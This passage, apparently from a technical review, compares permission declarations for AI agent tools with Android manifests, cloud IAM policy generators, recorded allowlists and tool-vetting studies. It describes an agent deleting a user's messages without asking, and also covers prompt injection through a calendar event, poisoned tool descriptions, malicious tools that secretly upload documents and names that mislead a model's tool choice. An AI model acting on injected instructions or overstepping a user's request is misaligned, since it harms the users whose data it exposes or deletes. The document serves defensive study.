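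The researchers tested WHYPER on the descriptions of 581 apps, which contained 9,953 sentences. People had marked 763 of these as explaining a permission. WHYPER picked out 751 sentences, and 622 of them were correct, for a precision of 82.8% and a recall of 81.5%. A keyword search found about as many of the correct sentences but raised far more false alarms, such as treating "contact me if there is a bad translation" as a reason to read the address book. WHYPER's own mistakes included missing a game's invitation to blow into the microphone to put out a candle, because Android's documentation doesn't connect blowing with recording sound.

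Pandita and colleagues say that WHYPER doesn't try to detect lies. The developer writes both the description and the manifest, so a match between them shows only that the developer was consistent. A mismatch is more informative, because the phone enforces the manifest, so a developer can't leave out a permission that the app uses. If the scanning app uploads pictures, its manifest has to include `INTERNET`. If its description promised that everything stays on the phone, a program like WHYPER could report that nothing in the text explains the network access.

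The same check could work on the document server. A manifest generated from its code would list outgoing connections that the description of `convert_pdf` doesn't explain. The developer could satisfy the check by mentioning an online service there, but the user would then learn about the upload.

### Labels that the phone doesn't enforce

In July 2022, Google's store began to require a data-safety label for every app. The developer states on a form which kinds of data the app collects and which it shares with third parties. The phone doesn't use these answers to restrict the app, so the scanning app can still take pictures if its label leaves out photos, as long as its manifest includes the camera. As *KeyDroid* (2025) notes, Google can block an app's updates or remove it from the store over a false label, but it has to discover the discrepancy first.

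Arkalakis and colleagues compared apps' labels with their behavior. They downloaded 4,986 popular free apps and ran successive versions on two phones for five minutes at a time, recording which data each app read and sent. Of the 3,953 apps still available in September 2023, about 81% had at least one discrepancy. About 69% read data that the label didn't mention, and 44% sent such data over the network.

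The 81% isn't the share of developers who broke Google's rules, because the researchers counted every undisclosed access, including data that the app used only on the phone. Google counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone, and exempts data that a server processes only momentarily. Google also exempts transfers to companies that process data on the developer's behalf, so the 44% includes some omissions that the rules allow. However, the researchers couldn't detect data that an app had encrypted or heavily disguised before sending it.

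Even with these qualifications, the labels were poor evidence of what an app did. Several well-known apps read the phone's location without listing it on their labels. Each needed Android's permission to do so, so the enforced declaration showed access that was missing from the label. Of 99 apps by Google itself, 47 had discrepancies. Errors also tended to last. Between March and June 2023, 81 apps corrected their discrepancies, while 72 that previously had none developed some.

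Libraries from other companies, such as advertising networks, caused 59% of the discrepancies. A developer may not know what data a library takes, so most of the discrepancies could have occurred without dishonesty.

More recent studies use different methods and also find many omissions. In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) searched the code of popular games and found that labels covered only 36.4% of the potential accesses to sensitive data, while privacy policies covered 66.8%. Some of that code may never run, so the true gap could be smaller. The labels conflicted with the privacy policies for 53% of 7,770 games and 61% of 1,711 other apps.

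*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher rate, with at least one conflict between label and policy in over 90% of 6,051 apps. That figure is weak evidence. A language model extracted the statements from each policy, and the researchers compared 14 kinds of data twice, once for collection and once for sharing. If the model got 5% of these 28 comparisons wrong, independently of one another, about three-quarters of apps whose label and policy fully agreed would still appear to have a conflict. The rates for individual statements are more reliable. Of these, 33% of those about collection and 31% of those about sharing disagreed, mostly because the label omitted something in the policy.

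Fawaz and colleagues (2023) examined 1.1 million apps and found signs of both under-reporting and over-reporting in their labels. The table compares the two declarations.

| | Manifest | Data-safety label |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer lists | Permissions the app may use | Kinds of data the app collects and shares |
| If the developer omits something | That function fails | The app works as before |
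| If the developer lists too much | The app holds access it doesn't use | The app looks more intrusive than it is |
| Most common error in these studies | Unnecessary requests | Omissions |

### What carries over to agents

Tool descriptions and annotations are closer to Android's labels than to its manifests, because a tool works just as well if its description leaves out an upload. AgentBound's manifests, which borrow most of their vocabulary from Android, are closer to Android's manifests because a container enforces them. A host is therefore likely to encounter omissions if it relies on metadata, and mainly unnecessary permissions if it relies on enforced manifests.

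The Android percentages don't predict how often tool descriptions will be wrong. A label has to cover everything in an app, while a tool description usually covers one function, so it isn't surprising that discrepancies were far more common in apps than in tools, where Shi and colleagues' study of MCP servers implies a rate of about 13%. But that rate may be too low, because their checker doesn't read the code of outside libraries, and libraries caused most of the discrepancies on Android.

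An app's permissions are easier to judge than an agent's because an app's purpose is fairly fixed. Someone installing a coupon app can decide once whether it should read contacts. An agent's needs change with each request, so a manifest that covers every request will be too broad for almost any one of them, even if it describes the code accurately.

Android's permissions restrict code that a developer wrote in advance. With an agent, the model chooses which permission to use and when, and text from a stranger can influence that choice. A mail server's manifest can't permit the emails a user wants without also permitting those an attacker prompts.

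Some permission prompts can be avoided. The scanning app needs no camera permission if the user takes the picture in the phone's camera app, because pressing the shutter already shows consent. Similarly, a host could open a file picker and give `convert_pdf` only the document the user selected. Felt and colleagues mention such designs as a possible replacement for permission dialogs. But these designs work only when the user performs the action, and people often use agents so that they don't have to.

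Where Android still shows prompts, the operating system names the permission rather than the developer, so a request for the camera mentions the camera whatever the app's description says. An agent's approval prompt may instead repeat the tool supplier's description, which is how the user ends up approving a "local" conversion. A host that runs the server in a sandbox could show the address the server is trying to reach. When Arkalakis and colleagues wrote, however, Google planned to include information from the unverified labels in some Android permission prompts.

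Agents also request permission far more often than apps do. An app usually needs permission for the camera once, but a host may ask the user about every tool call. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action individually stopped more overreach than people who relied on standing rules. This seems to favour frequent prompts, although the participants supervised only 18 actions in one simulated day. The Android users who stopped reading permission lists did so over many installations, and a busy agent could produce that many prompts in an afternoon.

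## What have cloud policy generators shown?

Android developers wrote their manifests before anyone ran the app, and many requested permissions the app never used. Companies that run software in the cloud face the same problem on a larger scale, but they also have a record of what each program has done. The cloud provider's systems write this record, so a program's developer can't leave an action out of it the way a tool's developer can leave an upload out of the tool's description.

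### Identity and access management

A cloud service such as AWS rents out storage, databases and computing power. Programs use these by sending it requests, and its identity and access management (IAM) system allows or refuses each one. An administrator gives every user and program an identity and attaches policies to it. A policy lists actions, such as reading a file, and the resources they apply to, such as one storage folder. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows.

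Cloud permission policies are hard to write because there are so many possible permissions. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 20,000 actions across over 400 AWS services. AWS offers 1,473 ready-made policies for common uses, but these are broad. Developers often choose even broader ones, such as a policy that allows every action on every resource, and indefinitely postpone tightening them.

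### Drafting a policy from a log

IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool, drafts a narrower policy from past activity. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the process.

1. An administrator chooses an identity and a period of up to 90 days.
2. Access Analyzer reads that period in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, and finds the services and actions that the identity used.
3. It drafts a policy that allows those actions, with placeholders where the names of resources should go.
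4. The administrator reviews the draft, adds or removes actions, and fills in the placeholders.
5. The administrator attaches the new policy and removes the old, broader one.

The fourth step can take some work. For some services, Access Analyzer shows only that a program used the service, not what it did there. It also doesn't identify individual data events, such as reading or uploading a file in S3, AWS's storage service. The administrator of a program that only reads files therefore has to know that it doesn't need to write or delete them. CloudTrail doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, which allows a program to give another service a role's permissions, so the draft omits it even if the program needs it.

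The 90 days are a maximum, and users may well choose a shorter period. AWS recommends the shortest period possible so that the draft is ready sooner, and its tutorial, *Generating a policy based on access activity*, uses seven days. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* also lists a limit of 25 GB of logs per draft, which a busy account might reach before 90 days.

### Removing permissions that nobody used

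Google Cloud's IAM recommender starts from the permissions an identity already holds and suggests which to remove. Google groups permissions into roles, and its *Overview of role recommendations* explains how the recommender reviews them.

1. It compares the permissions in a role with those the identity used in the last 90 days. By default it waits until it has 90 days of data. Administrators can reduce the wait to 30 or 60 days for roles in a single project, but the recommendations may be less accurate.
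2. A machine-learning model picks out unused permissions that the identity will probably need, and the recommender keeps them. If people who use permissions A and B usually use C as well, the model may keep C for someone who has used only A and B.
3. The recommender proposes removing the role or replacing it with a smaller one.
4. An administrator accepts or dismisses the proposal. Nothing changes automatically.

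The recommender never proposes more access than an identity already has, with one exception for Google's own service accounts. A bad recommendation can still stop a program from working. If the administrator chooses one of Google's standard roles as the replacement, the identity may also keep many permissions it has never used, and Google sometimes adds permissions to those roles.

The recommender also counts a permission as used when a program only checks with Google Cloud whether it holds that permission. An intruder who checked what a stolen account could do would therefore make the account's unused permissions look necessary.

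### A recovery step that runs once a year

Suppose a company has a job that backs up its documents every night. Each March, staff hold a recovery drill in which the job copies the documents back. One day in August, an intruder steals the job's credentials. The job has a broad policy that allows everything, so the year's log contains three kinds of activity:

```text
every night   read documents, write backups
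10 March      read backups, write documents
2 August      list users, create an access key
```

A generator that allows exactly what it finds in the log would produce a different policy for each of these periods:

| Period | Recovery allowed | Intruder's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April to 29 June | No | No |
| 1 July to 28 September | No | Yes |
| The whole year | Yes | Yes |

Recovery fails under the first policy. Most omissions from an allowlist are soon obvious, but nobody notices this one until the next drill because the backups still run every night. If the company loses its documents before then, it will discover the missing permission when it tries to restore them.

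The second policy is worse because it explicitly permits the job to create an access key, so anyone who steals the job's credentials again can create one. The full-year policy allows recovery, but it also lets the job overwrite the live documents on all other nights of the year. Access Analyzer couldn't produce that policy anyway, because it covers at most 90 days.

If the 90 days start at a random point in the year, they have a 25% chance (90/365) of including the drill and the same chance of including the intrusion. A longer period raises both chances equally. Ignoring rare actions doesn't help either, because the drill and the intrusion each happened once.

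Generators handle unobserved permissions differently. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper on tightening AWS policies, assumes that a policy shouldn't allow more than the log shows, so its method would remove the recovery permissions. Google's model might keep them if other customers' backup jobs use the same combination of permissions. It wouldn't remove the intruder's permissions, because Google Cloud's recommendations preserve any access that an identity has already used, according to a company blog post. Google Cloud also flags accounts that can impersonate accounts in other projects, since this could give someone unintended access, but the recommender can't safely suggest removing the permission if an account is using it.

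### How long should the generator watch?

Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, treat a policy as a prediction of which permissions people will use. The prediction is wrong if the policy denies a permission someone needs or grants one they don't use. Sanders and Yue compared three ways of generating policies on 5.2 million AWS log entries. The simplest, which they call naive, gives each user the permissions that user exercised during the observation period. The other two use machine learning. Their related patent application, *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (2020), describes grouping users who behave alike and giving each member every permission that anyone in the group has used, which reduces missing permissions but adds excess ones.

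A year later, Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, measured the effect of the observation period. Their data came from a software company that used 77 AWS services and let its staff do everything, so the existing policy had not restricted what appeared in the log. It covered 4.7 million events by 38 people over 16 months. The researchers generated a policy from one period, tested it on the period immediately afterwards, and repeated this across the whole log. Each policy received two scores:

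```text
needed access granted  =  granted and used / all used
excess access granted  =  granted but unused / all unused
```

The first should be close to 1 and the second close to 0, but the company's figures show why both are hard to achieve. The average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over all 16 months. A policy based on one month would block many actions that people needed later. A policy based on all 16 months would allow a typical user about 100 actions that went unused in a given month, though staff joining and leaving makes this number imprecise.

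Changing the length of observation was the only way to adjust the naive method's balance between too many and too few permissions. Sanders and Yue varied it from three to 120 days, and longer periods granted more permissions, both needed and unneeded. Their new method searches the log for patterns, such as one user repeatedly performing one kind of action on one service. It scores each possible rule by how much of the log the rule covers and how much unused access it grants, and an administrator sets the relative weight of the two. With 30 days of data, the new method granted more of the needed access than the naive method did with 120 days, and less excess access than the naive method did with three days.

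To compare observation periods, the researchers combined the two scores across many weights into a single number, where 1 is perfect:

| Days observed | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9963 |
| 15 | 0.9985 |
| 30 | 0.9993 |
| 45 | 0.9991 |
| 60 | 0.9987 |

The best result came from 30 days of data, but all five results were close. The new method can generalise from patterns, so it depends less on seeing every action. In a separate comparison, it scored 0.9973 and the naive method scored 0.9269.

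These scores make the policies look better than they would seem to someone who needed a rare permission. The first score counts every event, so common actions dominate it. If the backup job makes two requests each night and two more during the drill, a policy that blocks recovery still grants 730 of the year's 732 requests, or 99.7%. The second score has a very large denominator. The comparison of observation periods had 510 million possible combinations of user, action and other details, so a policy that granted only 1% of the unused ones would still allow about five million of them.

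The test also treats every action people took as one they needed. If an intruder had been active during the test period, a policy would have scored lower for blocking the intruder.

Sanders and Yue left out events generated by programs because those events were so consistent that simple methods could produce accurate policies from the log. The backup job is similarly consistent, except on the days of the drill and the intrusion.

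### Generating the policy from code

A log can include the recovery step only after someone has run it. IAM Policy Autopilot, an open-source tool that AWS launched in late 2025, reads the program's source code instead of logs. It handles Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and has handled Java since May 2026 (AWS, *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation*, 2026). It also supports Terraform plan files, which describe the cloud resources a company is about to set up (AWS, *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026). Filieri and colleagues, who work at AWS, explain how it builds a policy from a program.

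1. It finds the program's calls to AWS and works out which service each one uses. This takes some care, because about 9% of operation names belong to more than one service.
2. It looks up the permissions that each operation requires. Some operations cause one service to call another, so it adds the permissions for those calls too, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, uploading a file to encrypted storage can require a permission from the encryption service, which the program's code never mentions.
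3. It combines the permissions into a policy and records which line of code, or which chain of services, led to each one.

No language model takes part, so the same code produces the same policy unless AWS's reference data has changed.

Filieri and colleagues tested Policy Autopilot on ten small applications, each written in four languages. Its policies let nine of them run. The tenth failed because the hand-compiled list of calls between services lacked an entry, which the researchers have since added. To measure excess permissions, they removed actions from working policies until they could remove no more without breaking the application. On average, Policy Autopilot's policies allowed 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as this minimum, depending on the language. Even the best combination of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many. Policies written by the language model Claude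 Opus 4.6 allowed about 1.45 times the minimum, but only 19% to 90% of them worked, depending on the prompt and the surrounding files.

In a larger test on a chatbot application, 11 of 12 components ran with the generated policies. The twelfth called AWS through a helper library that Policy Autopilot doesn't analyse. The generated policies allowed 586 actions in total, 37% fewer than the 937 in the policies the application's developers had written, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as about 60%. Most of the reduction came from one component, and without it the figure is 14%. For two other components, Policy Autopilot allowed nearly three times as many actions as the developers had, because it included shared code that those components never ran in the tests.

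The backup job would get quite different permissions from its log and from its code:

| Activity | 90-day log | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | Included | Included |
| Yearly recovery | Included only if the drill falls in the period | Included |
| Intruder using stolen credentials | Included if the intrusion falls in the period | Not included |
| Feature that the company never uses | Not included | Included |
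| Harmful action written into the program | Included if it runs in the period | Included |

Policy Autopilot usually can't determine from the code which storage folder or database a program will use, so it allows the action on all of them. The backup job could restore its documents but also overwrite files in the company's other storage. Filieri and colleagues suggest starting with a policy based on the code and later using Access Analyzer to remove permissions the program doesn't use. For the backup job, that could remove the recovery permission that the code-based policy had correctly included.

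### Allowlists from an agent's recorded calls

Operating systems had similar tools before the cloud did. Systrace, released in the early 2000s, could record a program's system calls during a training session and turn them into a policy. The program audit2allow, a companion to the Linux security system SELinux, reads a log of refused operations and writes rules to permit them. This helps when SELinux has blocked something legitimate, but an administrator who ran it after a blocked attack and accepted the rules without reading them would let the attack succeed next time.

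AgentPerms, an early-stage open-source program, does this for agents that use local MCP servers. The user works with the agent as usual while a proxy records its tool calls. The program then writes an allowlist of the tools the agent called and the folders it touched, and the proxy enforces it. For the document server, a few weeks of recording might produce:

```text
recorded   search_docs   query = "lease"
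           convert_pdf   path = "leases/2025.pdf"
           convert_pdf   path = "taxes/2025.pdf"

inferred   allow   search_docs
           allow   convert_pdf in leases/ and taxes/
           block   everything else
```

This allowlist is narrower than the one generated from the server's metadata. It blocks `delete_doc`, which the user never needed, and limits `convert_pdf` to two folders. It still allows the upload, because the proxy records the agent's conversion request but not where the server sent the file. AWS's log is more informative about AWS's own services because AWS carries out the requests itself.

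The developer of AgentPerms reports that an example policy stopped all eight attacks in a built-in test, counting calls sent to a person for approval as stopped. This policy comes with the program, so the test shows that its rules work as written, but not that recording an agent produces good rules. A better test would follow Sanders and Yue's method. It would generate a policy from a few weeks of an agent's work, then count the needed calls the policy refused and the unused access it granted in the weeks after.

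The recording shows only what the agent did, although the developer describes the resulting permissions as the minimum the agent "actually needed". If a recorder had been running when the agent in Yan's example deleted a researcher's messages without asking, it would have logged those deletions as normal use. It would also have treated calls that an attacker caused through prompt injection as normal use. AgentPerms adds its own restrictions on some dangerous actions, including shell commands and sending email, whatever the recording contains. The developer chose these restrictions by judging which actions are risky, and the developer's examples do not include deleting messages.

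Agents are also less predictable than backup jobs. An agent may search for a file by name on one occasion and list a whole folder on the next, even for the same request. If it uses a particular tool in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n recorded runs include that tool is:

```text
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If the agent legitimately needs a tool in 5% of runs, 20 recorded runs have a 64% chance of including its use, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. If the agent also oversteps the user's request in 5% of runs, 60 runs are just as likely to include an example, and the generator will allow it. Recording more runs makes the policy more complete but does not help the generator distinguish legitimate actions from mistakes.

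Once in force, the policy also affects later recordings, because the agent can't successfully use a tool that the policy blocks. A new policy based only on successful calls can therefore never restore a missing permission. Counting refused calls would fix this, but would also count an attacker's refused attempts. AWS says Access Analyzer reviews denied actions when it drafts a policy, so an administrator should check that none of them are in the draft.

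Recorded allowlists should therefore suit an agent with one repetitive job, such as filing invoices, better than a general assistant. A general assistant may use a program's account, but it does whatever people ask, so its log will probably look more like the 38 employees' logs than a backup job's.

### What logs add to declarations

A log can help users find excess permissions even when a tool's declaration is accurate. By release 3.0, the document server's manifest correctly listed the permissions for its new import and email tools, but a log of tool calls would show that the user had never called either one. The user could then disable both tools and remove the permissions that no other tool needed. Comparing the manifest with the code would not have identified those permissions as unnecessary.

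If the log covered network traffic, it would show the server connecting to the conversion company every time the agent converted a file, which would make the permission look essential. The corrected description and the new manifest would also list the connection. All three would be accurate, but none would show whether the user was willing to send a lease to that company.

Somebody has to make that decision, though writing it down may not take long. The backup job's owner could fix both errors in its policy by stating that the job restores documents during recovery and never manages users. An administrator could turn such a statement into a fixed rule, as AgentCore's customers do in Cedar, and apply it to any policy the generator drafts from the log.

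## What evidence can a policy use that the tool did not supply?

The backup job's owner knew what the job was for and what it must never do, information that was in neither its log nor its code. An agent's user and the organisation that runs the agent can supply the same kind of information with little effort. Evidence about a tool's code takes more work, because somebody has to run the tool or read the code. The table lists the main sources, starting with those that take the least effort.

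| Evidence | What it takes | What it shows about `convert_pdf` | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Nothing extra | The task needs the text of one lease | What the code does |
| The organisation's limits | An administrator's time | Leases may not go to outside companies | What the code does |
| System calls | A test run | The tool opens a file and a network connection | What the tool sent, and why |
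| Trial run with mock services | Stand-ins for the outside services | The tool sends the lease to a conversion company | Code that the test didn't trigger |
| Source analysis | The source code | Every place where the code might send data | Whether that code ever runs |

### The task and the organisation's limits

The user's request can rule out permissions that a tool accurately declares. For example, an agent asked for the text of a lease doesn't need `delete_doc`. But users rarely mention what they would object to. Someone who believes the lease is converted locally won't think to forbid uploading it.

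A policy can use limits that the organisation sets itself. A company can forbid sending leases to outside firms without knowing that a tool called `convert_pdf` exists, so the rule doesn't depend on any tool's description. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduces an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, software for enforcing such limits. One option confines an agent's code to the files and network domains that a policy allows. Companies will be able to apply these limits to particular agents through Intune and Entra, which they already use to manage devices and identities.

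An organisation can still use a tool's description as a claim to check. Microsoft, describing its own internal practice, says it watches for data leaving in ways that "don't match a tool's declared purpose". A converter described as local that contacts an outside company would stand out because its behaviour contradicts its description.

Such limits apply to every task, so a company that bans all outside transfers also prevents an employee with a good reason from sending the lease to a solicitor.

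### Watching the tool and reading its code

A tester can run a tool on a sample document while software records its system calls, as in model-carrying code. The record would show `convert_pdf` opening a network connection, but not whether the connection carried the lease or only checked for a software update.

A trial run with mock services gives clearer evidence. The tester replaces outside services with stand-ins that record whatever they receive, then gives the tool an invented lease. If the text of that lease arrives at a stand-in, the tool uploads documents. The trial can still miss uploads, because a tool that uploads only large files would pass a test with a small one, and a dishonest developer could write code that uploads nothing when it detects a test.

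Source analysis covers branches that nobody ran, but it may also flag code that can never run. All three methods need access to the program. With a remote server, a tester can send an invented lease and examine the reply, but can't see where else the server sent the lease.

### How much does each kind of evidence help?

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) measured this for the decision to admit or reject a tool. It used 16 tools based on real open-source MCP servers, eight benign and eight malicious. Each malicious tool is a variant that keeps the original's function and description but adds harmful code. For example, one benign tool converts PDFs to text, and its malicious variant also sends the document's contents over the network. Other variants misuse stored login tokens or delete items from a GitHub project.

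ToolGuardian first turns the evidence into facts with a fixed vocabulary. For the document server's converter, they might look like this:

```text
capability(convert_pdf, network_access)
accesses_data(convert_pdf, private_documents)
effect_mismatch(convert_pdf, undeclared_network_access)
```

The last fact records that a trial run revealed a connection missing from the description. A separate set of rules then determines whether the tool is rejected or admitted with restrictions, with a warning, or freely. The researchers wrote these rules in answer set programming, where a programmer states conditions and a solver works out what follows from them. The same facts always produce the same decision, and an auditor can see which rule produced it.

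The researchers added one kind of evidence at a time:

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Benign tools rejected, of 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Also system calls | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| Also observed effects from trial runs | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Also source analysis | 7 | 2 | 81% |

A policy that sees only descriptions has to treat a variant exactly as it treats the original. If the collection consisted entirely of matched pairs, the policy's accuracy would be 50%. But three variants come from one GitHub client and some benign tools have no variant, so a policy could have scored somewhat higher by guessing well.

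System calls raised the accuracy to 81% because the policy stopped rejecting five benign tools, but it did not reject any more malicious ones. Trial runs exposed one more malicious tool, and source analysis exposed another, but source analysis also led the policy to reject two benign tools. One of these was a terminal controller, whose code can start programs, execute code and capture the screen. These abilities are alarming, but a terminal controller is meant to have them.

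Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so an organisation that fears a leak more than the loss of a useful tool might reasonably prefer source analysis despite its lower accuracy.

The sample is very small. The gap between 88% and 81% is a single tool, and a 95% confidence interval for 14 correct decisions out of 16 runs from about 62% to 98%. The scores also count a restricted admission as an admission. In both middle tiers, the policy restricted all eight benign tools and every malicious tool it failed to reject. It admitted no benign tool without restrictions in any tier. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that restrictions cause friction, but they don't report whether the restricted tools remained useful.

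The researchers also tried replacing the rules with a conventional scoring program and with a language model. All three methods reached 88% when they used observed effects. When it used source analysis, the scoring program rejected every malicious tool but also five of the eight benign ones.

### Why reading the code blocks too much

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why source analysis tends to reject useful tools. The analysis can establish that a tool writes files, but usually not where, because the agent supplies the location when it calls the tool. Such a tool could overwrite any file, so a policy that permits writing in only one folder has to reject it altogether.

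Their remedy combines the analysis with small sandboxes inside the tool.

1. The tool's developer wraps each file or network operation in a sandbox from a trusted library.
2. A program analyses the code, lists the tool's effects, and confirms that the sandboxes cover them and that no code can alter the sandboxes' settings.
3. When the agent calls the tool, the user's software sends limits for that call, such as one folder and no network.
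4. The sandbox compares the actual file or address with those limits just before the operation.

The researchers tested this on three programming scenarios, each with an acceptable and a harmful version. In one harmful version, a tool described as writing a file also sent usage statistics to an outside server. An ordinary sandbox around the whole server missed this, and in another scenario it blocked a change the user wanted. Source analysis alone stopped all three harmful versions but also stopped an acceptable one. The combination handled all six correctly.

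Six cases are only a demonstration, and the researchers supplied the right policy for each. Developers would also have to modify their tools. A user could in principle confine a remote `convert_pdf`, but only with its developer's cooperation and attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence that the server is running the code somebody analysed.

### Rewriting the description from the code

DCIChecker compares a tool's description with its code. TRUSTDESC, built by Ye and colleagues, discards the description and writes a new one in three steps.

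1. Starting from the function that handles the call, the software collects the code that the call can reach, and a language model removes branches that this tool never uses. One charting tool contained code for custom styles, but nothing ever passed it a style. Without this step, a model described the tool as offering custom styles.
2. A model writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code.
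3. The software turns the new description's statements into small tasks, has an agent carry them out, and removes any statement that the results contradict. In one case the description claimed that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error instead, so the software corrected the description.

A developer could put text in the code to mislead the model in the second step. To prevent this, TRUSTDESC first deletes all comments, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters, and has another model remove promotional words such as "best" from the names. Ye and colleagues found that misleading names succeeded 44.7% to 67.4% of the time, but agents were choosing between the renamed tool and an otherwise identical tool, so chance alone would give 50%. The rate also showed no upward trend.

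The new descriptions worked slightly better than the developers' own. On 208 tasks involving 52 tools, agents succeeded 84.1% of the time with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones, averaged over four models that wrote them. That is a gain of 3.6 percentage points, which the paper's headline figure gives as a relative improvement of 4.3%. Half of the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have favoured those descriptions. The cheapest commercial model produced a description in 26 seconds for about one cent. The researchers also rewrote seven published examples of poisoned descriptions, and the new versions contained none of the harmful text.

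These tests measure whether an agent can choose and use a tool, but writing a permission policy requires knowing everything the tool does with the user's data. TRUSTDESC might even delete the statement that matters most for the policy, such as a correct statement that `convert_pdf` sends files to an outside company. Its third step drops statements it can't test by running the tool and checks the rest against a record of the agent's calls and their results, which might not show an upload.

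Some evidence suggests that the generated descriptions convey security details poorly. When the researchers removed the security checks from a tool and generated descriptions of both versions, agents still chose the weakened version 41.6% of the time. TRUSTDESC also doesn't examine the code in external libraries, and it assumes that the tool's code is available and not malicious. It is a good remedy for careless or manipulative descriptions of non-malicious code, which probably includes the document server's code.

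### What signatures and store reviews establish

A digital signature on a manifest shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the manifest is true. If the developer of `convert_pdf` signs the outdated description, the signature is valid and the tool still sends the lease off the laptop.

Signatures help once somebody discovers the upload, because a platform can then trace it to a developer and revoke that developer's software. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) requires signed code "to establish provenance and enable revocation". Signing is one of five requirements that the company announced for MCP servers in the Windows registry, while warning that they might change. The table shows how far each would help with the converter.

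| Requirement | What it establishes | Would it reveal the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code | Who published the code | No |
| Tool definitions that can't change at run time | The agent sees the definitions the developer registered | No |
| Security testing of exposed interfaces | How the server responds to the tests | Perhaps, if testers watch the network |
| Package identity | Which package a running server belongs to | No |
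| Declared privileges | What the server asks for | Only if the declaration covers network access |

Microsoft expects the requirements to prevent attacks such as tool poisoning. Fixed definitions would make it harder to replace a harmless description with a poisoned one after approval, but a developer can register and sign a poisoned description as easily as a harmless one.

According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, the tools, descriptions and schemas that a server returns at run time must exactly match those in its manifest. This check is limited because it compares one statement by the developer with another.

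Windows gets more protection from containment. In the preview Microsoft documents, a contained server runs under a separate account and can't read the user's files without permission. But the server can reach the internet, and the user grants file access to the whole host application, not to a single server. If an employee lets the document server read a folder, every other contained server in that host can also read it, including the weather server.

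Other directories check more of what developers write. Anthropic's *Connectors directory* separates verified connectors, which the company reviews for security, reliability and compatibility, from community connectors, which pass automated checks but get no in-depth review. Anthropic also requires accurate descriptions and a read-only or destructive label on every tool. Missing labels account for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's help pages, but they are much easier to detect than false ones.

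OpenAI requires a tool's description to match its behaviour and may reject a tool whose behaviour is unclear from its description. Developers must also explain to OpenAI why each annotation is correct. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a rejection made because the annotations did not appear to match the tool's behaviour.

A reviewer's evidence is more independent than the developer's, and a rule against misleading descriptions gives honest developers a reason to correct theirs. But tests from the outside can't show everything a server does. Anthropic asks for a test account when a server requires a login. A reviewer who used one to convert a sample PDF would get the right text back, but the result wouldn't show whether the server had sent the file to a conversion company.

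### When harmless tools are dangerous together

Even complete and truthful descriptions of every tool can leave out a serious risk. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. With all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal the data.

Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which the malicious instruction was in a Google Calendar event. The agent read it through a calendar server and could act on it through a tool that runs code. The maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the session, because users routinely combine tools from several suppliers. Whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do.

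The document server supplies private data, and it can also supply untrusted content if the user saves PDFs from strangers. An instruction hidden in one of those PDFs can leak the data only if the agent has a way to send it to the attacker. A mail server provides one, but the conversion company doesn't unless the attacker works there.

Combinations of tools can also cause leaks without an attacker. Adam and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to copy a settings file containing a secret key into a new project, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The agent did both, which published the key. Each tool worked as described and as the user had asked.

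To test whether a policy could catch such cases, Ravindran and Deochake wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. In their worked example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits both actions. ToolGuardian blocks the sequence under a rule that amounts to this:

```text
block the workflow if
    one step reads sensitive data
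    and a later step changes something on an outside service
    and no exception allows that flow
```

The rule checks the order of the steps, not whether the update contains anything from the database. It is therefore hard to evade by rewording or encoding the data, but it would also block an employee who read some records and then updated an unrelated project.

The rules, the scoring program and the language model all decided the 20 scenarios correctly. That shows little about new situations, because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. Removing parts of the policy was more informative:

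| Version of the scoring program | Single calls correct, of 12 | Multi-step cases correct, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 8 |
| Without rules on combinations | 12 | 4 |
| Simplified further | 10 | 2 |

Without the rules on combinations, the program judged every individual call correctly but allowed four harmful sequences. The language model also did worse when the researchers removed the explicit rules from its instructions. With the same facts about the tools, it got only 15 of the 20 scenarios right, blocking four acceptable ones and allowing a harmful one.

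### Permissions for effects

A rule such as "may send email" names a tool and leaves open what happens through it. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose granting effects instead. An effect consists of an action, the thing it acts on, and, where relevant, a recipient and an amount. A grant for one task lists the allowed effects, and a checkpoint compares every call with that list:

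```text
C         the effects that the task's grant allows
κ(call)   every effect that the call could have
permit the call only if κ(call) ⊆ C
```

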